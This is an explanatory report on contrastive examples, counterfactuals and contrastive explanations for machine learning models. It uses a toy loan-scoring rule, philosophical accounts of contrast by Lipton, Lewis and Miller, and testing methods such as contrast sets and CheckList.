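# Contrastive Examples and Counterfactuals for Explaining Machine Learning Models

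## What contrastive examples and counterfactuals are

Contrastive examples and counterfactuals are two tools for finding out what a machine learning model responds to. Both involve considering how the model's output would change if an input it has already processed were different. Researchers use them to explain single decisions, such as a refused loan, and to find faults in models ranging from credit scorers to language models. A contrastive example is an altered copy of an input, compared with the original. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some condition had been different, such as "had the applicant not missed a payment, the lender would have approved the loan." The two often rely on the same edit, which is probably why people confuse them, but a counterfactual is a larger claim and is harder to establish.

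### A loan decision as a function

For these purposes, a trained model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. Training sets the function's internal numbers, usually by fitting them to past cases, and is finished before anyone asks for an explanation. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) treats a classifier (a model whose output is one of several categories) as a function that assigns a category to every possible combination of input values. This includes combinations nobody has ever submitted, so the question of what the model would do with them has a definite answer.

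The variables that make up the input are its features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that research on the internal workings of neural networks often uses the word differently, to mean any meaningful piece of information that researchers can extract from a network's internal activity. Below, "feature" always means an input variable.

Take a lender that scores applicants on three features, with money in thousands of pounds:

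score = income/10 − 2 × missed payments + savings/5

The lender approves any score of 4 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, one missed payment and savings of 5 scores 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, so the lender refuses the application. Here is that application with four altered copies.

| Version of the application | Income | Missed payments | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 40 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Refuse |
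| Slightly higher income | 45 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | Refuse |
| Higher income | 50 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Approve |
| More savings | 40 | 1 | 10 | 4 | Approve |
| No missed payment | 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Approve |

Each altered copy is a contrastive example. The copy with an income of 45 gets the same decision as the original, but it is still informative because only income changed and the score rose by half a point. Experiments are unnecessary for anyone who can read the scoring rule, but most real models have no rule that short. The toy model is useful because we can quickly check an experiment's conclusion against the arithmetic.

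### What a counterfactual adds

"Had there been no missed payment" is the antecedent of a counterfactual, the condition that it supposes to be different. For this model, the last row of the table is enough evidence for the counterfactual, but a contrastive example does not always support one. A contrastive example reports two inputs and their outputs, which is accurate whatever the edit was. To support a counterfactual, the edit has to remove the cause that the antecedent negates and treat everything else correctly.

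Removing the cause can take more than changing one entry. Suppose the lender's form also included a credit-bureau rating, which the missed payment had already lowered. Setting missed payments to zero would leave the rating low, so the missed payment would still affect the model's input. The edited form would show how the model treats that one entry, but not what the model would have done for an applicant with a clean record.

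Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a survey of methods for interpreting language models, define a textual counterfactual as the result of a targeted intervention on the text with everything else held equal. But a text has no separate entry for a property such as the writer's gender. The cues may include a name, a pronoun and a remark about a husband, and an editor would have to change all three to remove the information.

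Treating everything else correctly needs some account of what depends on what. A structural causal model supplies one: it is a set of equations, each giving the value of a variable as a function of its immediate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill. Leaving out some details, the equations are:

- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
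- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on the grill

With the gas connected, the igniter pressed, the meat on and the knob at 3 (high), the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Consider the claim "if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare". To evaluate it, one intervenes on the flame, which means setting it to a chosen value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. Formally, "flame = 1" replaces the line for the flame, and the other lines stay as they are. Solving again gives rare meat, so the claim is true. The gas level is still 3, because an intervention changes the effects of the altered variable but not its causes. One therefore cannot infer from the low flame that the knob was turned down.

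The lender's scoring rule is also a small structural causal model. The three entries cause the score, which in turn causes the decision. No entry depends on another in the rule, so computing the counterfactual only requires changing missed payments from 1 to 0 and recalculating. In the applicant's life, the entries may well depend on each other. If the money for the payment would have come out of savings, for example, a correct counterfactual would have to lower savings too.

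### Claims about the model and claims about the world

A counterfactual claim can be about the model or about the world. A model-level claim is about what changes the model's output, such as "With no missed payment on the form, the score would have been 5." A world-level claim is about what changes the outcome in reality, such as "With no missed payment, this applicant would have gone on to repay the loan." Analyzing the scoring rule can't show whether the world-level claim is true.

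Janzing and colleagues (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, formalize the separation by giving every feature two variables: the true value, which is a property of the person, and the value entered into the algorithm. The true value ordinarily determines the entered one, but an experimenter can break the link by typing 0 for a person who did miss a payment. The algorithm's output depends only on what the experimenter typed. Calculating the effect of an input therefore requires knowing only that inputs cause outputs, not how income, savings and missed payments affect each other outside the computer.

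Changing an input can change a model's prediction without changing the real outcome. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) stresses that a model's prediction is always an effect of its inputs, but the thing it predicts may cause those inputs or share a cause with them. For instance, losing a job could lead both to a missed payment now and to a default later. If that were the only link between the two, removing the missed payment from the record would add two points to the score but would not change the chance of repayment.

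Because of this kind of gap, *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that counterfactuals generated without a causal model resemble causal insights, but people should read them only as descriptions of a decision boundary, the border in the space of possible inputs where the model's decision switches. This warning seems right about applicants but goes a bit too far about the model, since on Janzing and colleagues' account the entries do cause the score.

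The two kinds of claim also differ in whether anyone can check them. Anyone who can run the model can check a model-level counterfactual. In this example, they would change missed payments to 0, run the model again and see that it outputs 5. Feder and colleagues (2021) note in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that counterfactual predictions usually can't be observed, but that explaining a model is an exception because the causal system is the predictor itself. The check is valid only if the lender hasn't retrained the model since the original decision.

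It also assumes that the same input always produces the same output, which is false of a language model that samples its answers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* defines a counterfactual query as one that holds all other external factors fixed, given what was actually observed. The random draw used in sampling is one of those factors. An experimenter can reuse the same draw for both inputs, or run each input many times and compare how often each answer appears. The second method describes the model's tendencies but doesn't explain the particular answer it gave.

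We cannot rerun a person's life to see what would have happened under a different decision. Van Buuren's textbook page *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live another four years on the standard treatment and one year after a new kind of surgery. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors will never learn how long she would have lived after the surgery. Statisticians call the two figures potential outcomes. They call the fact that only one can be observed the fundamental problem of causal inference, usually citing Holland (1986), *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Likewise, nobody will ever observe whether the refused applicant would have repaid this loan. Lending to the same person next year would be a different loan in different circumstances. A randomised trial could estimate how outcomes differ on average between people who get loans and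 people who don't, but it would not recover the missing outcome for any one of them.

### Two directions of work

Statisticians and people who explain models both use counterfactuals, but often in opposite ways. Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, compare the two fields by splitting every counterfactual into an IF part and a THEN part. Researchers in causal inference fix the IF part and study the THEN part, for example by asking how long Joyce would have lived if she had had the surgery. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make model outputs understandable, typically fix the THEN part and search for an IF part that would produce it, for example by asking what a loan application would have had to look like to be approved.

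On the loan example the forward question has exactly one answer. Set missed payments to zero, keep the rest, and the score is 5. The backward question has a great many. Even with the missed payment still on file, approval requires only that

income/10 + savings/5 ≥ 6, or equivalently income + 2 × savings ≥ 60.

The applicant's score is 50. The decision would change if the applicant had an income of 50, savings of 10, or an income of 46 with savings of 7. A method that reports just one of these options usually picks the one nearest to the original application, which may depend on how distance is measured.

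In causal inference, the IF part is clear, and the difficulty is that half of the THEN part can never be observed. In explainable AI, where Shmueli and colleagues take the model as given and deterministic, running the model once gives the THEN part, and the difficulty is choosing which IF to present. The fields can still help each other. For example, the paper discusses the counterfactual explanation "if you were not a woman, you would have received the loan". This explanation describes a model, but it gives researchers a reason to investigate the institutions that generated the model's training data.

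### Conflicting terms

These terms have no settled definitions. In their survey, Calderon and Reichart use "contrastive examples" for texts edited, typically as little as possible, to change the model's prediction, and "concept counterfactuals" for edits used to estimate the causal effect of a concept on the prediction. Other authors use the terms interchangeably. Under the heading "Counterfactual explanations", *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) defines a contrastive explanation as the minimal changes that would alter a model's decision, and a paragraph later calls its own version a counterfactual explanation.

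Surveys disagree on which term is broader. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) classifies counterfactuals as one type of contrastive explanation, alongside adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model fail). *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) instead uses "counterfactual" as the broader term, covering both contrastive explanations and "consequential recommendations". For a loan applicant, a contrastive explanation identifies the profile that would have got the loan, and a consequential recommendation identifies the actions that would have led the applicant to that profile.

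Ignatiev and colleagues, who work on explanations with logical guarantees, define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that can be given new values to flip the prediction while the other features stay fixed. For the refused applicant, income, savings and missed payments each qualify on their own. A conjunctive counterfactual explanation, in their terms, must *guarantee* the flip even when some of the other features vary. "No missed payments" does so as long as income stays at 40, because income then contributes 4 points by itself and savings cannot be negative. Raising income to 50 yields a score of exactly 4, so the approval is lost if savings fall by a single pound. Most other authors' terms do not distinguish between these two edits.

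In this report, a contrastive example is an input made by changing another input, so that the two can be compared to see which features affect the model's output, whether or not the decision flips. A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened if some condition had been true. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the model gives a different, chosen output, and it is usually the nearest such input that a search can find. Most of Calderon and Reichart's "contrastive examples" are counterfactual explanations in this sense. A contrastive explanation is an answer to the question "why this output rather than that one?"

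In that question, the output that occurred is called the fact, and the output the questioner contrasts it with is called the foil. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses these terms because some authors call the foil "the counterfactual case", which can be confused with the counterfactual that negates a cause. For the refused applicant, "approve" is the foil and "no missed payment" is the antecedent.

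## Choosing what to compare the output with

Someone has to choose the foil before a contrastive explanation can begin. This choice is easy to overlook because people often leave the "rather than" part of a why-question unsaid. Miller (2018), who formally defines contrastive explanation, retells a story from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. Someone asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and he replies that banks are where the money is. His answer explains why he robs banks rather than corner shops, but the questioner wanted to know why he robs banks rather than earning an honest living.

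The same misunderstanding can occur with a classifier. Suppose a model labels a picture "crow" and a user asks why it chose that label rather than "magpie", another of Miller's examples. The user needs to know what distinguishes the two birds, such as the magpie's white patches. Feathers may also have contributed to the label, but magpies have feathers too. If the foil were "bat", feathers would be a good answer.

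Miller observes that people tend to ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and that the foil is what they expected to happen. The simplest way to find the foil is therefore to ask the person what they expected. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of someone trying to fix a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also make the engine run, so removing one of them might just leave the car unable to move. Asking why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* is much more likely to lead to the fault. By the same reasoning, the best foil for a misclassified input is usually the correct label.

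### Which causes answer the question

Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a cause explains a contrast. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which is always enormous. A foil narrows down which information to give, because the answer should leave out anything that would also have been in the foil's history had the foil happened. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, which is in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but the answer should leave it out because it would also have been a cause of a trip to any of the others.

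In Miller's account of Hesslow, an explanatory factor must have caused the effect in the object being explained and must be absent from the comparison objects. Suppose a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The cigarette meets both conditions, but oxygen meets only the first, since the barns that didn't burn also had oxygen.

Lipton's Difference Condition requires a cause of the fact and the absence of a *corresponding* event in the history that led to the foil not happening. Lipton argues for it with a counterexample to Lewis. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it was a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But it wouldn't explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. It would fail the Difference Condition, because the corresponding event, an invitation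 from Oxford, would also have happened.

Lewis looks at what *would have been* in the foil's history, while Hesslow and Lipton look at what was actually missing. Hesslow's test works best when the same factor could be present in both objects, as a cigarette could be in either barn. Lipton's also covers outcomes that each have their own causes, but it needs a way to decide which events correspond, and Lipton admits he has no principled account of this. He also leaves open what to do when there are several differences, or when there is only one case, as when the mercury in a single thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose.

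This last problem is less serious for models. Lipton suggests that comparing two cases is usually a substitute for an experiment nobody can do. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Doctors compare Smith with Jones because they can't compare Smith with a version of himself who never developed paresis. With a model, researchers can come close to that experiment by changing the input and running the model again.

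A foil is still useful because "what would have had to be different?" is a backward question, and as the loan example showed, such questions can have a great many answers. According to Lipton, a specific foil narrows them down by specifying which alternative to consider. If the foil comes from a second actual case, it also holds fixed everything the two cases share. For example, a drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years. If we instead ask why India has a famine when other countries with the same drought do not, the drought is held fixed, and India's failure to build up food reserves is a better answer.

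### Do we need contrasts at all?

Temple argues in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988) that the contrastive and ordinary readings of a why-question should be equivalent. On this view, "Why P rather than Q?" means only "Why P and not Q?" One natural way to answer would be to explain P and then point out that P ruled out Q.

Lipton replies that this procedure fails for pairs of events that could both have happened. Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it too, yet we can explain why Smith rather than Jones became ill if only Smith had untreated syphilis. The procedure also fails for incompatible events, because it makes the choice of foil irrelevant. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs especially well. The altitude may explain why he beat Christie, but not why he beat Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. Under the procedure, the altitude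 would explain both contrasts equally well, because we would only need to explain Johnson's win and note that nobody else could then have won.

Ruben also doubts that contrasts need special treatment. *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, by Shan, reports his proposal that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining why P, and why P eclipses Q. Shan again uses paresis to object that one patient's illness doesn't eclipse the other's, yet the contrast has a good explanation. Shan has more sympathy for Hitchcock's proposal, which is to explain why P happened *given* that either P or Q did. But a defender of contrasts can accept that, since the background assumption still includes the foil.

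There is also a good argument against making every explanation contrastive. Markwick points out that someone who asks why a piece of copper burned green may just want to know what produces a green flame, without another colour in mind. A researcher studying a model's internal mechanism may be in the same position. But a classifier chooses its output from a list of labels, so a user who asks about that output usually has another label in mind. Temple and Ruben may prefer to phrase the question differently, but the answer will still depend on which label that is.

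### Miller's definitions

Miller distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question. An *alternative* question is about one case and an imagined foil: "Why did the model label this image Bee rather than Fly?" A *congruent* question is about two actual cases: "Why did the model label this image Bee and that one Fly?"

Both definitions use structural causal models and build on work by Halpern and Pearl. Roughly, a set of variable values caused an outcome if the values and the outcome both occurred, and changing those variables in some way would have prevented the outcome, possibly with certain other variables held at their actual values. The version used here allows the set to include more values than necessary. A partial cause is any part of such a set.

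A contrastive cause is a pair: the values that some variables actually had, and the values the same variables take in the contrasting case. For an alternative question, the pair must meet five conditions:

1. The actual values are a partial cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not occur.
3. Under some intervention, the contrasting values would be a partial cause of the foil.
4. Every variable in the pair has a different value on each side. This is Miller's version of the Difference Condition.
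5. No larger pair meets the first four conditions.

Miller's example is a small table for classifying arthropods. Here are three of its rows:

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |

Suppose a classifier gives one of these labels only if all five entries match, and it has labelled an image Bee. Setting the stinger to "no" and the wings to 2 would change the label to Fly, so the contrastive cause of Bee rather than Fly is (stinger yes, wings 4) against (stinger no, wings 2). The legs and eyes helped produce the label Bee, but they fail the fourth condition because they are the same for a fly. The fifth condition means that the answer can't mention only the stinger. Removing the stinger alone would give an input that matches no label, which would be enough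 if the foil were "anything but Bee". The foil Spider would require changing all five entries.

A congruent question compares the first image with a second one that the classifier actually labelled Fly, so no intervention is needed. The first image's values must be a partial cause of Bee, and the second image's values a partial cause of Fly. The difference and maximality conditions apply as before, so there are four conditions instead of five. The answer is again the stinger and the wings, because each label in this toy classifier has only one possible set of entries.

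Real images of flies vary much more, and two of them may differ in ways that have no effect on the label. The blog post *Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"* gives the example of a friend who bought a house when the writer did not. The friend has black shoes and the writer has red ones, but this difference doesn't explain the purchase, because the friend would still have bought the house even if the shoes had been red. A difference between two actual cases is only a possible explanation until someone has checked the matching counterfactual.

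Miller defines a contrastive *explanation* by adding the questioner's knowledge to the definition of a contrastive cause. The pair has to be a contrastive cause in every situation that the questioner considers possible and in which the cited values hold. It also has to be informative, so the questioner can't already be certain of it.

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, found a problem with this part. Miller had built on an early definition of explanation by Halpern and Pearl, which Halpern later revised. McAreavey and Liu consider a forest fire that starts if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where there is spilled benzine. The questioner knows that lightning struck and that any match would have landed on benzine, but not whether anyone dropped one, and asks why there was a fire rather than no fire.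 Miller's definition gives four answers, including that nobody dropped a match, and none of them mentions the lightning.

Their repair keeps the difference and maximality conditions but allows any definition of ordinary explanation to be plugged in. The actual values must be part of an explanation of the fact, and the contrasting values must be part of an explanation of the foil under some intervention. Plugging in the early definition reproduces Miller's, as long as the fact and foil can't both be true. With Halpern's revised definition, or a newer one by Borner, "no match" stops being an answer and lightning becomes one. Both also count the fire as an explanation of itself, so some answers still need to be filtered out.

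Even with an agreed fact and foil, "the difference" can be ambiguous. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) define two problems. One is to find the smallest change to a case, and the other is to find short, similar reasons for the two outputs. Their example is a large white bird with webbed feet and a beak pouch. One rule labels any bird with a pouch a pelican. Another labels a bird a seagull if it is small, has no pouch, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The smallest change that makes this bird a seagull is to remove the pouch and make it small. The solution to the second problem also gives it a grey wing, even though the bird already has a white body and webbed feet, because "grey wing" is a shorter reason.

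### Separating two labels in a text classifier

These definitions assume that someone has already listed the variables. A neural text classifier instead turns text into a long list of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found a way to isolate the part of that list that separates a fact from a foil.

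The classifier's last step multiplies the list, *h*, by a set of weights for each label to get that label's score. The model therefore prefers the fact to the foil exactly when

(fact weights − foil weights) · *h* > 0.

Suppose *h* has only three numbers, which measure dental words, years of experience and medical words, and a biography has *h* = (1, 1, 2). The weights are (2, 1, 2) for dentist, (0, 1, 2) for surgeon and (0, 1, 0) for accountant. The scores are 7, 5 and 1, so the model outputs "dentist". Subtracting the surgeon weights from the dentist weights leaves (2, 0, 0), so the 2-point gap comes entirely from the dental words. Subtracting the accountant weights instead leaves (2, 0, 2), so 4 points of the 6-point gap come from the medical words. Experience raises all three scores equally, so it doesn't affect either comparison.

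Jacovi and colleagues project *h* onto this difference between the weights, which preserves the gap between the two scores and discards everything else in *h*. They test a candidate cause by removing it, either by masking words or by erasing from *h* the directions that reveal a concept such as gender. They then measure how much this changes the fact's share of the probability, P(fact) / (P(fact) + P(foil)).

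Jacovi and colleagues first tested a RoBERTa-large model on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model had to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Researchers already knew that such models tend to choose "entailment" when all the main words in the second sentence also appear in the first. Jacovi and colleagues showed that this evidence counts almost entirely against "neutral". Removing it had an effect of 0.433 when the foil was "neutral", but only 0.006 when the foil was "contradiction". They also paraphrased second sentences to add a negation without changing the meaning. The model treated the negation as evidence for "contradiction", with an effect of 0.195 when the foil was "entailment" and 0.051 when it was "neutral".

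Their other main dataset, BIOS, contains short biographies, which the model had to sort into 27 professions. Erasing gender information had by far its largest effect on the choice between "paralegal" and "attorney", at 0.804. The effect on the next pair on their list, "professor" and "teacher", was 0.225. In the dataset, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. Masking only names and pronouns gave a similar pattern. When the model had output "paralegal", masking them changed that label's share by about 10.5 percentage points against "attorney" but by only 0.02 points against "composer". An auditor who chose "composer" as the foil could easily have concluded that the model doesn't use gender.

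Jacovi and colleagues also looked for the words that led to individual mistakes on SNLI, a similar dataset of sentence pairs. In their examples, the explanation computed without a foil usually matched the one computed with the correct label as the foil. This suggests that an explanation with no stated foil may still have an implicit one.

The concept-erasing version removes only information that a linear classifier can detect in the model's last layer, so even if erasing a concept has no effect, the model may still have used that concept in an earlier layer.

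### Writing the question down

Before running any test, it helps to write the claim as a sentence of this form: "In this case, the output was [fact] rather than [foil] because [candidate cause] was [actual value] rather than [contrasting value]." Five things should then be explicit, as in this example based on BIOS:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Fact | The model outputs "paralegal" |
| Foil | The model outputs "attorney" |
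| Case or cases | One biography and an imagined alternative |
| Candidate cause | Female rather than male names and pronouns |
| Model or world | Model |

For a congruent question, the third row would name two actual biographies, and the foil would be the output for the second. If the candidate cause has several parts, the table should list them all, because changing only one may produce neither the fact nor the foil.

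The claim in the last row, "She became a paralegal rather than an attorney because she is a woman", has a similar fact, foil and candidate cause, but it is about her career, so rerunning the classifier can't test it.

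## Changing one feature at a time and measuring the effect

With the fact, foil and candidate cause on paper, the simplest test is to change the candidate cause, leave the rest of the input alone and run the model again. The full procedure has a few more steps:

1. Name one feature and the new value it will take.
2. Make a copy of the input in which only that feature differs.
3. Make at least one control edit, which is a copy with a change that should not matter.
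4. Run the model on the original and all the copies, with the same settings.
5. Compare the scores as well as the labels.
6. Repeat with many other inputs.

A control edit, like a placebo in a drug trial, is needed to measure how often the output would have changed anyway.

### Scores and labels

The refused loan applicant scored 3, one point short of approval. If the lender's form also has a reference number that the scoring rule ignores, changing that number can serve as the control edit.

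| Edit | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Refuse |
| New reference number (control) | 3 | Refuse |
| Missed payments from 1 to 0 | 5 | Approve |
| Income from 40 to 45 | 3.5 | Refuse |
| Savings from 5 to 7.5 | 3.5 | Refuse |
| Income to 45 and savings to 7.5 | 4 | Approve |

Modest rises in income and savings each add half a point to the score, and together they are enough for approval. Neither is enough alone, so someone who recorded only the decisions would conclude that the missed payment matters and that these rises do not. The decision shows only which side of the threshold the score is on, so it hides any change in the score that doesn't cross the threshold.

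The measured effect also depends on the size of the edit. Removing the missed payment has four times the effect of raising income by 5, but raising income by 20 would have had the same effect. Calling one feature more important than the other makes little sense without saying how large a change in income is comparable to one missed payment.

The scores from single edits are enough to predict the joint effect here because the rule adds its terms. Suppose the lender also gave a bonus point to anyone with an income of at least 45 and savings of at least 7.5. Adding up the effects of the single edits would still give a score of 4 for the joint edit, but the real score would be 5, and only testing a copy with both changes would reveal the bonus. Single edits also miss causes when either one is enough to produce the decision, since removing one leaves the other in place. With 20 features there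 are 190 pairs and over a million possible combinations, so people usually test the combinations they suspect matter, or have an algorithm search for one that flips the decision.

### Models whose answers vary

When a language model samples its answers, a single flipped label is weak evidence that the edit caused the change. Suppose a company uses a language model to label complaint emails "escalate" or "do not escalate", and an auditor wants to know whether the label depends on threats of legal action. The auditor collects 200 emails that contain a threat, deletes the threat from each and reruns the model. The label flips for 30 of them, or 15%. As a control, the auditor also paraphrases each original email with the threat left in. This flips 12 labels, or 6%, so the net effect of deleting the threat is 9 percentage points.

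How far off could that be? If we treat the two sets of 200 results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.15 × 0.85/200 + 0.06 × 0.94/200) ≈ 0.030.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 3 to 15 points. The threat probably has some effect, but we can't tell from the data whether it is small or fairly large.

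Both edits started from the same 200 emails, so it is better to compare them email by email. Suppose 8 emails flipped under both edits, 22 flipped only when the threat was removed, and 4 flipped only when it was paraphrased. The difference is still 18 out of 200, but the standard error falls to √(26 − 18²/200)/200 ≈ 0.025, and the interval narrows to about 4 to 14 points. These calculations assume 200 genuinely different emails. The auditor would learn much less from 200 variants of one template.

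The direction of the flips also matters. If 15 emails went from "escalate" to "do not escalate" and 15 went the other way, removing the threat would have made the labels less stable without making escalation less common. The auditor also can't identify the 18 emails in which the threat made the difference, because some of the flips would have happened anyway. Running each version of an email many times would let the auditor estimate the threat's effect on that email. Rerunning the unedited emails would show how many of the 12 control flips came from random sampling and how many from the new wording.

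### When an edit changes something else

Deleting a legal threat also makes an email shorter and calmer, and it may remove other information, such as the sum of money in dispute. The paraphrase control can't expose these problems, because a good paraphrase keeps the length, the tone and the sum. The auditor needs a control that makes the same unwanted changes but leaves the threat in.

| Unwanted change | Control edit that keeps the threat |
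|---|---|
| The email gets shorter | Delete an unimportant sentence of the same length |
| The tone gets calmer | Rewrite the threat politely |
| The sum in dispute disappears | Delete only the sum |

If politely worded threats flip 28 of 200 labels, tone could account for nearly all of the original 30, and the 9-point estimate for legal threats is no longer credible. If they flip only 13, tone is probably not the problem.

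Even careful human editors find it hard to avoid side effects altogether. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review. The words they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average, and by even less for long reviews, so the minimal edit depended heavily on who made it. The edits also left traces that BERT, a language model from 2018, learned to detect. It distinguished revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

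### Edits that change the right answer

The film reviews were used to try to fix models as well as test them. Text classifiers often rely on words that correlate with the correct label but don't determine it. In this dataset, simple models associated "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Editors who reverse a review's sentiment have no reason to change its genre, so in a training set that combines both versions, called counterfactually augmented data, "horror" appears equally often with each label.

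Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on about 1,700 original reviews. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that here used only word frequencies, correctly classified 80.0% of the original test reviews but only 51.0% of the revised ones. BERT's accuracy fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. Adding the revised reviews to the training data raised the support vector machine's accuracy to 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revisions. Adding the same number of original reviews instead gave only 54.3% on revisions, so the extra data alone can't explain the improvement. Training on the augmented data also usually improved accuracy on text from other sources. For example, BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews was 85.1% after training on the augmented data and 80.0% after training on an equal amount of original data.

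Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. They used a language model to write looser versions with more varied wording. Sentiment classifiers improved when trained on these versions, and in some settings did better than when trained on hand-made revisions. Looser edits therefore seem better suited to training than to measuring the effect of a feature, since they change many things at once.

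Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used similar edits purely for testing. A contrast set is a small group of variants of one test example, usually with different correct answers. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write the variants, because they know what it is supposed to measure. They also recommend writing the variants without looking at any model's outputs, because otherwise the set will reflect that model's weaknesses. For most of the ten datasets they tried, an edit took one to three minutes.

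They also introduced a stricter score, contrast consistency, which is the share of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original. Here are four of their results:

| Task | Original test | Contrast examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Checking a sentence against two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
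| Attaching phrases in a parse | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last row shows an error that ordinary testing can miss. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase modifies "talks", but if it is changed to "with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". The parser nearly always attached the phrase to the same word in both versions, apparently because it defaulted to one of the two words regardless of what came after "with".

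Gardner and colleagues tested whether the edited examples were just harder by answering questions that others in the group had written for four datasets. Their own scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, much less than the models' scores fell on three of the datasets. On the fourth, which contains arguments for and against claims, the model's drop was also small, at 4.6 points. They also stress that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a failure shows the model is wrong near that example, but a perfect score can't show that it is right, because nobody can write every possible variant.

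Current models are far stronger than the ones in these experiments, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

### Edits that should change nothing

Contrast sets mostly test whether a model changes its answer when it should. It is just as important to test whether it keeps its answer when it should. CheckList, a testing method and software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, includes both. The tester makes a table with language abilities, such as handling negation or names, as the rows, and three kinds of test as the columns:

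- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the output unchanged, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline.
- A directional test makes an edit that should move the output one way, if at all. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests don't need labeled inputs, because they only compare the model's outputs with each other. Ribeiro and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on commercial sentiment models. Google's model failed 20.8% of tests that switched locations, and Amazon's failed 24.8% of tests that added random web addresses and usernames. Adding insults to tweets made Google's score more positive by over 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

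An invariance test counted as a failure only if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. This rule sensibly ignores borderline cases where a tiny change in probability flips the label. But it also passes a model whose probability moves a lot without crossing the threshold for changing the label, the same problem as in the loan example.

The best-controlled result came from a reading comprehension model. Given a text like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor and the woman was not, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the model wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time, so its preference depended on the occupation and was not a general preference for male names.

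Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those with no guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs they rated worth fixing. Those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates for generating examples found 6.2. These averages are rough because each group had six people, but most of the benefit seems to have come from being told what to look for.

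Edits that leave the output unchanged can also serve as explanations. A semifactual explanation has the form "even if X, still P". For the loan applicant, "even if your income had been 49, we would still have refused you" is true, because the score would have been 3.9. This edit moves a relevant feature almost to the threshold. *Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead changing irrelevant features as much as possible while keeping both the output and the distance to the decision boundary the same. For the loan, an alterfactual explanation would be a copy of the application with a completely different reference number and the same score of 3.

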